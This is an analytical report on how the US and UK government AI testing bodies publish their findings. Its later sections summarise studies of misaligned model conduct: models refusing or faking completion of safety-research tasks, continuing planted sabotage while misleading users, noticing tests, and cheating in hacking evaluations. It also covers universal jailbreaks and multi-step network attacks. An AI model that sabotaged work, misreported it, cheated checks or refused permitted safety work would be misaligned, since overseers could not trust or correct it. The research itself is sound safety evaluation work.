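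These accounts are good evidence that the testing led to repairs. They are weaker evidence of how secure the products were, because each company chose which flaws to describe, had already dealt with those, and was unlikely to mention any it had left alone. The center published its own account that month, and NIST's summary opens with Trump's instruction to collaborate with leading American developers. The center thus presented its discovery of flaws in American systems as the result of a partnership, but described flaws in DeepSeek's as "shortcomings and risks".

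### What system cards contain

System cards are the other main outlet for these findings. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of how much a company may disclose about government testing. It says that both the US center and the UK institute tested the model before release, focusing on weapons, cyber-attacks, safeguards and misalignment.

The card devotes two short passages to the center's own work. The first describes a week of biology testing with other US government partners, which assessed whether the model could suggest accurate laboratory protocols and useful ideas to experts "in a national security context". Anthropic gave no result. The second describes a week of cyber tests, in which the model attempted hundreds of hacking challenges by itself and helped human experts with real tasks. The testers found "a number of novel vulnerabilities" in existing software,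 which the center planned to report to the software's maintainers. Anthropic did not give a score or the number of vulnerabilities.

Anthropic reported much more about its own tests in the same card:

| Subject | What the card reports about the US government's test | What it reports about Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | The question, the partners and the length of the test, but no result | Scores on a range of tests; in one trial, people using Claude models scored about twice as well as people with only the internet |
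| Cyber | Type of tasks, length and computing used; some new vulnerabilities, but no score | A success rate of 93% per attempt on the Cybench hacking challenges it ran |
| Nuclear | That the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models since February 2024 | None, because Anthropic runs no nuclear tests of its own |

The missing biology result matters because Anthropic's conclusion was a close call. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 did not need the company's next level of safeguards, ASL-4, but its automated tests had become too easy for the model and could no longer rule out the relevant abilities. It relied mainly on trials with people and on experts who tried to misuse the model, and warned that its margin for ruling out the risk was narrowing. The government's biology test independently checked the same question, but readers cannot tell whether the result supported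 Anthropic's decision.

It is also unclear who decided to leave the result out. Anthropic wrote the card, but the government may have asked it to. The government's role is clearer for nuclear risks. Anthropic said it does not publish those results. It also said the nuclear agency protects secret information by giving even the company only high-level measures and guidance. Anthropic promised both institutes a "minimally redacted" copy of its report on the model's capabilities, so the government would see more of Anthropic's findings than the public did.

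The US center was less visible five months later in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July. None of the headings names the center, while two sections totaling about five pages cover the UK institute's testing, one on cyber and one on alignment. The US center may still have tested the model, since Anthropic thanked several unnamed outside testers and included a section on "additional external testing" of safeguards.

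Other cards from mid-2026 follow the same pattern. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 each listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found and none from the US center. It took this as a sign that the UK institute was better at the work, and pointed out that the institute has almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff. That may be right, but the cards can't confirm it, because the center could have found flaws that it or the company kept private.

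A system card is also a poor substitute for a government report because the company being judged writes it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, some of which depended on Anthropic's internal testing software and private methods. The US center ran its own tests, so its results could have provided the independent check that Simula found missing.

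### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's order on frontier models did not name the center. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber security agency, CISA, 60 days, until 1 August, to build the classified testing process and design the voluntary arrangement for early access.

The process is meant to set the threshold above which the NSA's director classes a model as a "covered frontier model". It covers only hacking ability, so it does not replace the center's work on biology, safeguards or agent hijacking.

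Under the voluntary arrangement, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that critical infrastructure operators, for example, could strengthen their defenses first.

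The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, which may come well before the public one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the only substantive difference from an earlier draft was that the draft had allowed 90 days. Trump declined to sign that draft over concern that it would stifle innovation.

The confidentiality terms also cover cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, according to the White House's text of the order. They protect what the developer hands over, and the order leaves the details to the agencies. The order neither forbids nor requires a public summary of the agencies' assessments.

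Lawyers saw the secrecy as a problem for companies too. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, pointed out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will cross a classified threshold, and that the public will not be able to comment on the criteria, as it usually can when the government sets standards. The firm also stressed that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like NIST, would make the decision. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners, although the order sets no penalty for declining.

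The agencies' capacity was also a concern. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, described CISA as "in tatters" after the administration cut a third of its staff and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Davis Wright Tremaine expected the center to play a meaningful part in the new reviews because it had so much of the government's technical expertise.

### Was the center told to stop publishing?

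The claim that the center had to stop publishing comes from one newspaper article, which relied on unnamed sources. A letter from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cites it as "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", by Amrith Ramkumar in The Wall Street Journal of 9 June 2026. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the June order into effect.

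The sources linked the instruction to growing worry that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The center was expected to keep testing internally and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction in her statement to the Journal, which called carrying out Trump's AI agenda a "whole-of-government effort".

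Later accounts dropped the word "pause". Transformer wrote in July that the administration had stopped the center from publishing its assessments. But the center published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that month, before the order's 1 August deadline. Those reports are inconsistent with a complete ban that lasted until the agencies had finished their work.

Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the pause, approved the two reports individually, or lifted the pause early. An exemption seems most likely, because the stated worry was about the abilities of the most advanced models, and the strongest of those were American. It would also fit the Action Plan, which asked the center to publish evaluations of Chinese models. But nobody has published the instruction, so its exact scope is unknown.

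Whatever its scope, the instruction cannot explain why the center published no reports on American models in the year between its renaming and June 2026. An instruction limited to American models would not have visibly changed the center's list of reports, though it could have stopped reports the center was planning.

The evidence since July is more consistent with a halt. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, said the center "has stopped publishing its research". The story dated questions from Congress to August, but Budd (2026) had written to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, on 26 June.

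### Who runs the center

The center also lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer reported that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, became acting director. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August asking why both directors had left and why the government had blocked the center from publishing assessments. Khanna writes in one passage that Fall resigned and in another cites reports that the White House ousted him.

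*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 12 October 2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. The officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

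By November, the center's staff may already have been reporting informally to a White House office. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked staff to do so, ABC News reported. If the October plan goes ahead, one of the officials who reportedly told the center to stop publishing will directly supervise some of its leaders. Supporters argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

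### Should the findings be public?

Some secrecy is easy to defend. Detailed instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards would help criminals, and the software vulnerabilities that the center found with Opus 4.6 had to stay private until somebody fixed them. Research on nuclear weapons raises the same problem more severely.

The argument that testing depends on companies' consent is harder to judge. Companies volunteer their models, sometimes months before release and without safeguards, and Ropes & Gray advised developers to check how their intellectual property would be protected before joining the new arrangement. A company that expected an embarrassing report might withdraw, and the government would lose its early access to the model. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that deeper access helped government testers find more sophisticated flaws, so the tests could get worse if publishing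 led companies to restrict access.

However, sensitivity cannot be the whole reason for the missing reports. The institutes published the two joint reports in 2024 with the companies' cooperation. They waited until the models had been released and left out the British biology findings and the details of the jailbreaks, so a report can omit sensitive material. The center has also continued to publish hacking scores for American models when it needed a comparison for a Chinese model, as in its report on GLM-5.2, and the UK institute has published reports on the hacking abilities of several American models. Scores of this kind for released models are evidently not too dangerous to publish.

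Budd argued for publication from a pro-industry position. He supported the NSA's involvement but said that open findings help later researchers and the companies themselves, and he asked the administration to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He praised the center for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could avoid unsafe products. The same reasoning applies to American models, which far more American businesses probably use.

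Critics quoted by ABC News worried that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The article compared AI testing with car safety, where government researchers run crash tests and publish the data. The comparison is imperfect because a crash test does not teach anyone how to cause a crash, but crash testing is an example of a government publishing unwelcome results about its own country's products.

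In June 2026, the administration forced Anthropic to disable a new model over security concerns, Sy and Hudgins reported in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. The directive barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Simula, and Anthropic complied by shutting both models down for everyone. The center seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer concluded that its evaluations had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers were fighting over. The center published no report on either model, so outsiders could not compare the government's evidence with its action.

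Pending legislation may not change this. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, and the broader draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million. Transformer's July account of the two bills mentions no duty to publish test results.

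## What did the UK institute publish besides reports on single models?

The UK institute's seven model reports are a small part of what it published after its renaming. Its list of blog posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, has 25 posts from the year before the renaming (about two a month) and 72 from then until the end of October 2026 (about three and a half a month). Six of the 72 are model reports, and the seventh report came out in December 2026. The other 66 posts are mostly estimates of trends, research papers, benchmarks, software for testers and news about partnerships.

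Readers could learn a lot from this material about how fast AI models were improving in general, but less about any particular model, because the institute often left out the models' names.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The main example is UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025. It pools results from the institute's tests of more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023 to show how the best models have changed. The report covers hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, loss of control and effects on society, and it names no models or developers.

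For each subject, the institute usually ran a model on every task ten times and calculated its average success rate. It plotted this rate against the model's release date and drew a line showing the best score so far, which rises only when a new model beats every earlier one.

In cyber, the institute also turned the results into a rate of change, using a method from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. Experts estimated how long each hacking task would take a skilled person. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so the institute could work out the length of task at which each model succeeds half the time. This is the model's *time horizon*. The institute then assumed that the best models' time horizon doubles at regular intervals:

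h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D)

Here h(t) is the time horizon after t months, h₀ is the horizon at the start, and D is the doubling time in months. The institute put D at roughly eight months and called this an upper bound, so the horizon may have been doubling faster. At that rate the horizon grows about twelvefold in 29 months, which fits the rise the institute reported, from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour in mid-2025.

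The institute found that the best models beat PhD-level experts by up to 60% on a private set of open-ended biology questions. That figure is relative to the experts' score of 38%, so the best models scored up to about 61%.

To test safeguards, the institute timed an expert looking for a universal jailbreak that would make a model answer harmful questions about biology. The expert took 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

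### What readers lose without names

The jailbreak result is hard to interpret because outsiders don't know which models were tested. It could mean that one company greatly improved its safeguards in six months, or only that one company had always taken more care than a rival. The institute wrote that such differences usually depend on how much effort a company puts into its defenses. It also wrote that some very recent models could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, but it did not name them, which would have helped businesses choose a model.

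Two models are also too few to show a trend. The institute acknowledged that progress on safeguards can look "rapid or very muted" depending on which systems and requests it measures. Computer Weekly's headline, *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, is therefore fair for the best-defended models but not for models in general.

Because the institute did not name the models, outsiders cannot check the pooled scores against developers' system cards or see whether one developer was responsible for most of the advances. For some models released before 2025, the institute tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date, which may make progress look slower than it was. Outsiders cannot correct for this either.

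Leaving out model names may have allowed the institute to publish more. It withheld its biology findings on two named models from the joint reports of 2024, but the Trends Report included scores on several kinds of biology test and a study in which non-experts wrote plans for a laboratory procedure with viruses. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan, compared with those who had only the internet. The institute did not say that anonymity made this possible, but it is a plausible reason, because anonymous results don't direct a would-be attacker to the most useful model or embarrass a developer whose cooperation the institute needs.

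The institute said it aimed to publish regular editions. Its list of posts includes no second edition by the end of October 2026, but the institute revised the doubling time in separate posts.

### How the doubling time changed in 2026

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post from May 2026, reported that in February the institute had cut its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from eight months to 4.7 months. The time horizon grows almost threefold in a year under the old estimate and almost sixfold under the new one.

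Part of the change may come from the different periods covered. The 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when developers began to release *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The chart in the Trends Report went back to early 2023. The institute also switched from the length of task that a model completes half the time to the length it completes 80% of the time. This probably made little difference, because in November 2025 the institute had found a doubling time of eight months at both levels.

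The faster rate holds up fairly well. When the institute left out any one model, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks, a different set, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The human comparison is the weakest point, because the institute timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

By May, the newest models were well above the trend, but the test was too easy to measure how far above. Only six of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. GPT-5.5 solved five of those six on every attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The institute said it was unclear whether these two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

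In this post the institute did name models. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. That estimate depends on a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which the institute set to keep results comparable over time.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from early July 2026, examined the effect of this token limit. When the institute raised the limit to 50 million tokens, the time horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens, so the trend in time horizons for models from the previous year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

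If the trend is 60% steeper, the doubling time is about five-eighths as long, which would shorten the 4.7-month estimate to about three months. This is only a rough guide, because the institute did not publish such a figure and the two trends cover different periods. The 14-hour horizon is also uncertain. It is longer than the 12-hour maximum the institute had given for its tasks in May, so it probably comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the tasks.

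Extra tokens do not always help. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. In a post on how to measure models, METR (2026) similarly wrote that a plain score is enough when more spending changes little, but that the measure has to account for spending when it brings large gains.

The Trends Report's estimate of an eight-month doubling time was too long for recent models. Any such estimate also depends on the test, period and budget used.

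### Did "security" narrow the research?

Adam Beaumont, the institute's director, thought the renaming had made a difference, and described a shift to a "clearer, more focused remit" in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, covers six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (mainly chemistry and biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The last two go well beyond what most people would call security.

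The posts themselves are a better test. In the table, each post has one theme, based on its title and summary. The shares exclude announcements.

| Theme | Posts in the year before the renaming | Posts from the renaming to October 2026 | Share since the renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, control and oversight | 0 | 16 | 27% |
| Methods and tools | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Cyber | 0 | 9 | 15% |
| Safeguards | 1 | 6 | 10% |
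| Human influence | 1 | 4 | 7% |
| Society, work and forecasts | 1 | 4 | 7% |
| Crime | 0 | 3 | 5% |
| Chemistry and biology | 0 | 2 | 3% |
| Several risks at once | 3 | 1 | 2% |
| Safety cases | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Announcements, partnerships and funding | 11 | 12 | Left out |
| Total | 25 | 72 | |

The numbers are small and some classifications are debatable. Four posts about hacking tests appear under other themes because their main subject is cheating, unauthorized behavior or measurement. Moving them to cyber would raise cyber's share to 22%, level with alignment. Either way, the institute published research on more subjects after the renaming than before.

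The largest theme is whether AI systems do what people want and whether people can detect it when they don't. It includes studies of how to monitor coding agents for sabotage, of whether models would undermine safety research, and of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. For the Trends Report, the institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model that reasoned openly about sandbagging, though a few models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently.

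The institute also continued to study how AI affects people. In December 2025, it published a study of political persuasion with more than 76,000 participants in *Science*. It found that how developers train and prompt a model affects its persuasiveness more than the model's size does, and that the techniques that make models more persuasive also make them less accurate. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, the institute found that 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a separate experiment, chatbots increased belief in accurate information about as much as internet searches did.

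Later posts cover sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* presents her team's findings from nearly 100,000 participants, including that people can come to want more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Little of this work would fit a narrow definition of national security.

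The posts on methods and tools contain less about models, but they help readers judge other results. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, for instance, UK AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts of agents at work and found refusals and faulty tool use, which can lower a score even when a model has the skill. The institute also released much of its testing software for others to use. It had started in April 2024 with Inspect, a general testing program, and later added ControlArena, for experiments on monitoring and restraining AI agents.

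The UK institute last used "Safety Cases" as a category for its posts on 10 February 2025, four days before it was renamed. A *safety case* is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. The institute continued to use the method for a time, publishing an example of a safety case for safeguards that May and mentioning the technique in its research agenda.

The new agenda leaves out bias, as ministers had said it would. None of the 25 earlier posts was mainly about bias either, so the renaming changed the institute's stated plans on the subject more than its published research.

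Chemistry and biology are a less obvious gap in what the institute publishes. Both posts in this group date from October 2026 and concern specialized biological AI tools, not chatbots. The institute declined to describe its work on dual-use science in its research agenda. The pooled figures in the Trends Report are therefore its main public evidence on whether general-purpose models could help with biological or chemical weapons.

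The institute's nine cyber posts all date from 2026, so the first came about a year after the renaming. In 2025, its new emphasis on security showed more in its posts on crime and safeguards, and in its partnerships, than in research on hacking.

### The US center's research

The US center published less research, and most of it is about how to test models. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The draft concentrates on what models can do, and Princeton researchers urged NIST in a comment to also cover how reliably they do it. The center has also published a statistical method, which it tried on 22 models, and a review of how organizations monitor AI systems in use. Its late 2025 post on cheating in agent tests has more on how models behave. CAISI based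 the post on the review of old test records that caught GPT-5 looking up Cybench answers online. At least 0.3% of all Cybench runs succeeded that way. In at least 4.8% of runs on the center's version of CVE-Bench, the model crashed the target server instead of using the intended flaw. Both rates pool all the center's runs, so they do not show which models cheated most.

NIST's list of the center's news also includes an item on GLM-5.3, a model that Z.ai released on 14 August 2026. The item is probably another model report, which would raise the center's total since June 2025 from five to six, all on Chinese models.

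### The international network changes its name

The British and American bodies also belong to an international group that dropped "safety" from its name. Ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its stated aims were to "advance AI safety" and to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

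The network's work had moved toward testing methods before its name changed. UK AISI and its Singaporean counterpart led the joint exercise of July 2025, which was mainly about how to test agents rather than the models' results.

The members describe the network's purpose differently. The British announcement stressed public trust in AI. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American center, CAISI, said it takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

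Members can more easily agree on technique. They published a list of shared practices for automated tests in February 2026 and a longer document after a meeting in Seoul that July. The longer document leaves out how to build a test, how to interpret the results, tests that try to break safeguards, and the particular problems of testing agents (NAAIMES, 2026, as the network now abbreviates its name). Many of the UK institute's most worrying findings come from tests of safeguards and agents, and members of the public would need the most help with interpreting results.

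## What has the UK institute reported about named models since late 2025?

The UK institute had gone back to naming models three weeks before it published its Trends Report, which did not name them. On 26 November 2025 it published test results for three of Anthropic's Claude models. By early December 2026 it had published results on at least 14 named American models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI.

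The two joint reports of 2024 each tested one new model on several subjects. The newer reports each cover one subject, and the UK institute wrote all the ones on American models without the US center. The 2024 reports were mainly about what a model could do, while about half of the newer ones are about what a model does when it has a chance to break the rules.

The table lists the reports on American models, along with the posts on models' conduct that fall outside the strict count of model reports. "Unclear" means that AISI's account does not give enough information to tell.

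| Date and subject | Models | Tested before release? | Developer's part | What a reader can compare | Narrowly about national security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025, sabotage of research | Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | Only Opus 4.5 | Anthropic collaborated | Claude models, and GPT-5 in part | No |
| Apr 2026, hacking | Mythos Preview | Yes | Anthropic gave access | Both companies' models | Yes |
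| Apr 2026, sabotage of research | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | Anthropic collaborated | Claude models only | No |
| Apr or May 2026, hacking | GPT-5.5 | Unclear | Unclear | Both companies' models | Yes |
| July 2026, cheating | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview | Unclear | AISI could read the full reasoning of three models | All five models | Partly |
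| Aug 2026, testing incident | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Not for Mythos 5 | AISI could switch off both companies' filters | Both models, with caution | Partly |
| Sept 2026, simulated attacks | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | AISI could switch off OpenAI's filters | OpenAI models only | Partly |
| Oct 2026, inquiry into the incident | Mythos 5 | No | Anthropic ran a parallel inquiry | Mythos 5 with other companies' models | Partly |
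| Dec 2026, hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | Unclear | AISI could switch off OpenAI's filters | OpenAI models only | Yes |

### Would a model sabotage safety research?

AI companies use their own models in research, including research on keeping later models safe. A model that deliberately did this work badly could make its successors more dangerous without anyone noticing. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests of whether Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 would do this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives the full method and adds OpenAI's GPT-5 to the models tested.

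The tests ran on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. In Petri, one AI model, the evaluator, plays every part except the model being tested. It writes the user's messages and makes up the results when the tested model runs a command. If the tested model refuses or mentions a test, the evaluator can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. Without guidance, the evaluator often invented implausible tools and obviously fake results, so the team gave it a detailed imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as the company might run it internally. The evaluator was always Sonnet 4.5, so this model also tested itself.

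The team varied four things:

- the aim of the research, such as making a model less inclined to protect itself from shutdown or less quick to report users to the authorities
- the activity, such as writing training data or choosing software to monitor a model
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the tested model worked alone or with a user

In every scenario, the tested model had ways to do the job badly on purpose. A grading model flagged a small share of the conversations as sabotage. Staff read some of these and judged each one a false alarm, usually because the tested model had a reasonable explanation for a poor choice. The institute therefore reported finding no sabotage by any of the four models. This is fairly good evidence that sabotage was uncommon in these scenarios, but weaker evidence that it never happened, because the team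 had no confirmed case on which to tune its grader.

The clearest finding was that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often declined to help with safety research, while Opus 4.1 did so much less often and GPT-5 hardly at all. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 sometimes objected to the aim of the research, arguing for instance that a model's wish to preserve itself could be valid. At other times they objected to taking part in their own training, or said that humans should make such far-reaching changes.

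The models refused about equally often whether the research would change them or another model, so the results don't support self-interest as the explanation. The aim of the research affected refusals much more. When working alone, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often marked a task as finished without attempting it, and occasionally started work after several automatic reminders.

Models also refused two tasks in the institute's own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format some text because the text described these tests. It also refused to help a researcher edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use, until the researcher explained why the work mattered. Opus 4.5 refused the second request even with the explanation. Refusals are less worrying than sabotage because the researcher can see them, but they can still slow safety work.

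### Did the models know they were being tested?

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Souly and colleagues measured this in two ways. First, they counted how often a model mentioned, without prompting, that it might be in a test:

| Model | Mentioned a possible test, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, early version | 12.7% | 17.1% |
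| Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 never mentioned one, but this is weak evidence because the institute could not read its reasoning. The comparison between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's is therefore much weaker than the comparison among the Claude models.

Second, they asked the models whether each session was simulated or a record of the institute's staff using Claude Code. On ordinary programming tasks, most models did worse than chance, and the best, Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But the models could tell the sabotage scenarios apart from real sessions, often because the scenarios were more sensitive than everyday programming.

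That second problem is hard to remove. The test still represents a model's behavior if the model would be equally suspicious of a real task of this kind, but it would miss a model that sabotages work only when it is confident that nobody is watching. The institute acknowledged this limit and noted that it had tested only one way a misaligned model could do harm.

### The second round of sabotage tests

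In April 2026 the institute repeated the exercise with four newer Claude models and 297 scenarios. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that none of them sabotaged research on its own initiative. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, the two models the institute tested before release, almost never refused to help.

The institute also added a harder test. It had another model write the beginning of a sabotage attempt, then gave this to the tested model as if it were that model's own earlier work. The tested model could then correct the problem or carry on.

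| Model | Continued the sabotage | Misled the user, among cases where it continued |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | None to measure |

The last column covers cases in which a model reasoned about sabotage in private but presented its work as harmless. The institute could not explain why Mythos Preview did this so much more often. It could detect the difference only by comparing the model's private reasoning with what the model told the user, so these results depend on access to that reasoning.

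The institute treated this test as less direct evidence than the first, since a model may never be partway through its own sabotage. But the situation could plausibly arise when several models share a long project and one has to take over what another has started. Opus 4.7's result shows that a recent and capable model doesn't necessarily behave like Mythos Preview.

These two rounds fit "loss of control", which Kyle had kept among the institute's subjects. They fall outside a narrow idea of national security because they don't involve a hostile state, a criminal or a weapon.

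### How far could the models get in a cyber-attack?

The hacking reports fit the institute's new name much better. They use two kinds of test, the first of which is a harder version of the 2024 capture-the-flag suite. By 2026 it had four levels, called technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert.

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges. AISI noted that no model could complete any challenge at this level before April 2025. It gave each model five attempts per challenge, with a budget of up to 50 million tokens at the two highest levels.

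This score is not directly comparable with the ones from 2024, because the joint reports counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, while the newer reports average over all attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would have an 89% chance of solving a challenge under the older rule, but would score only 20% under the newer one. The rise since 2024 is therefore steeper than the two sets of percentages suggest.

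The second kind of test is the cyber range, which tests whether a model can chain dozens of steps across many machines, as a real attacker has to. Separate challenges test only one skill at a time. "The Last Ones" is a range that simulates a company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to survey it, move from one part to the next and finally take over all of it, in 32 steps. GLM-5.2 later stalled at step 11.

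The models had up to 100 million tokens for each attempt:

| Model | Attempts that completed all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not in the text |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not in the text |
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, and GPT-5.5 was the second, about two or three weeks later. The GPT-5.5 figures here come from UK AISI's May post on how fast hacking ability is growing, which also includes the results for the newer version of Mythos Preview.

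With only ten attempts each, two models with the same chance of finishing would still show a gap as large as the one between three and six successes about a quarter of the time. The results on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on the equipment that controls an industrial site, make a real improvement more likely. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it and got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The newer version completed it in three of ten attempts.

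Based on this, the institute warned that a developer can noticeably change a model's abilities without renaming it. A report on "Mythos Preview" therefore describes the version the institute tested, and customers may get a better or worse one.

The ranges were also easier than real targets in some ways, with no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. It therefore advised companies to take ordinary precautions: installing security updates, controlling who has access and keeping good records.

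In April the institute promised harder ranges, and its December 2026 report covers one of them, "Zero Energy". The institute describes it as a company network with no deliberately planted way in, whose design had been through a security review. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it. Within eight months, the leading models went from completing a deliberately vulnerable network to finding their own way into one that its designers had tried to secure. The institute ran these tests without the models' cyber safeguards, so customers would not get the same results.

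These reports are the easiest to use for comparing companies, because the institute gave the same tasks to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Cheating in the tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from 21 July 2026, defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking its rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut. Examples include looking up the solution online and attacking a system that is not the target. The institute used an AI monitor to search records of its hacking tests for such behavior, and checked the monitor against examples that staff had found by hand.

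All five models tried to cheat in some of their runs. CyberScoop lists them as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Each model had 475 runs, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives 7.8% for Mythos Preview. Those rates correspond to 67 and 37 runs, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Both rates are minimums, because the monitor may have missed some cases.

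The more capable model cheated less often here, but the institute found no clear trend with ability across the five models. It thought how a company trains its models matters at least as much as ability. This is one of the few results that could help a customer choose between products, since an agent that takes forbidden shortcuts in a test may also take them at work.

Asking the models did not work well, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some described it as allowed. The institute accepted that a few of these answers may have been misunderstandings, and it did not treat cheating as proof of intent to deceive. Reading the models' reasoning was not enough either, because they often cheated without reasoning about it. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

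METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol suffered significantly from cheating, which could distort the institute's own results too. The institute said that staff read the transcripts behind all its published scores and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating had inflated them. That is reassuring for the April figures, but it depends on people and software catching every case, and the institute expected cheating to become harder to catch as models improve.

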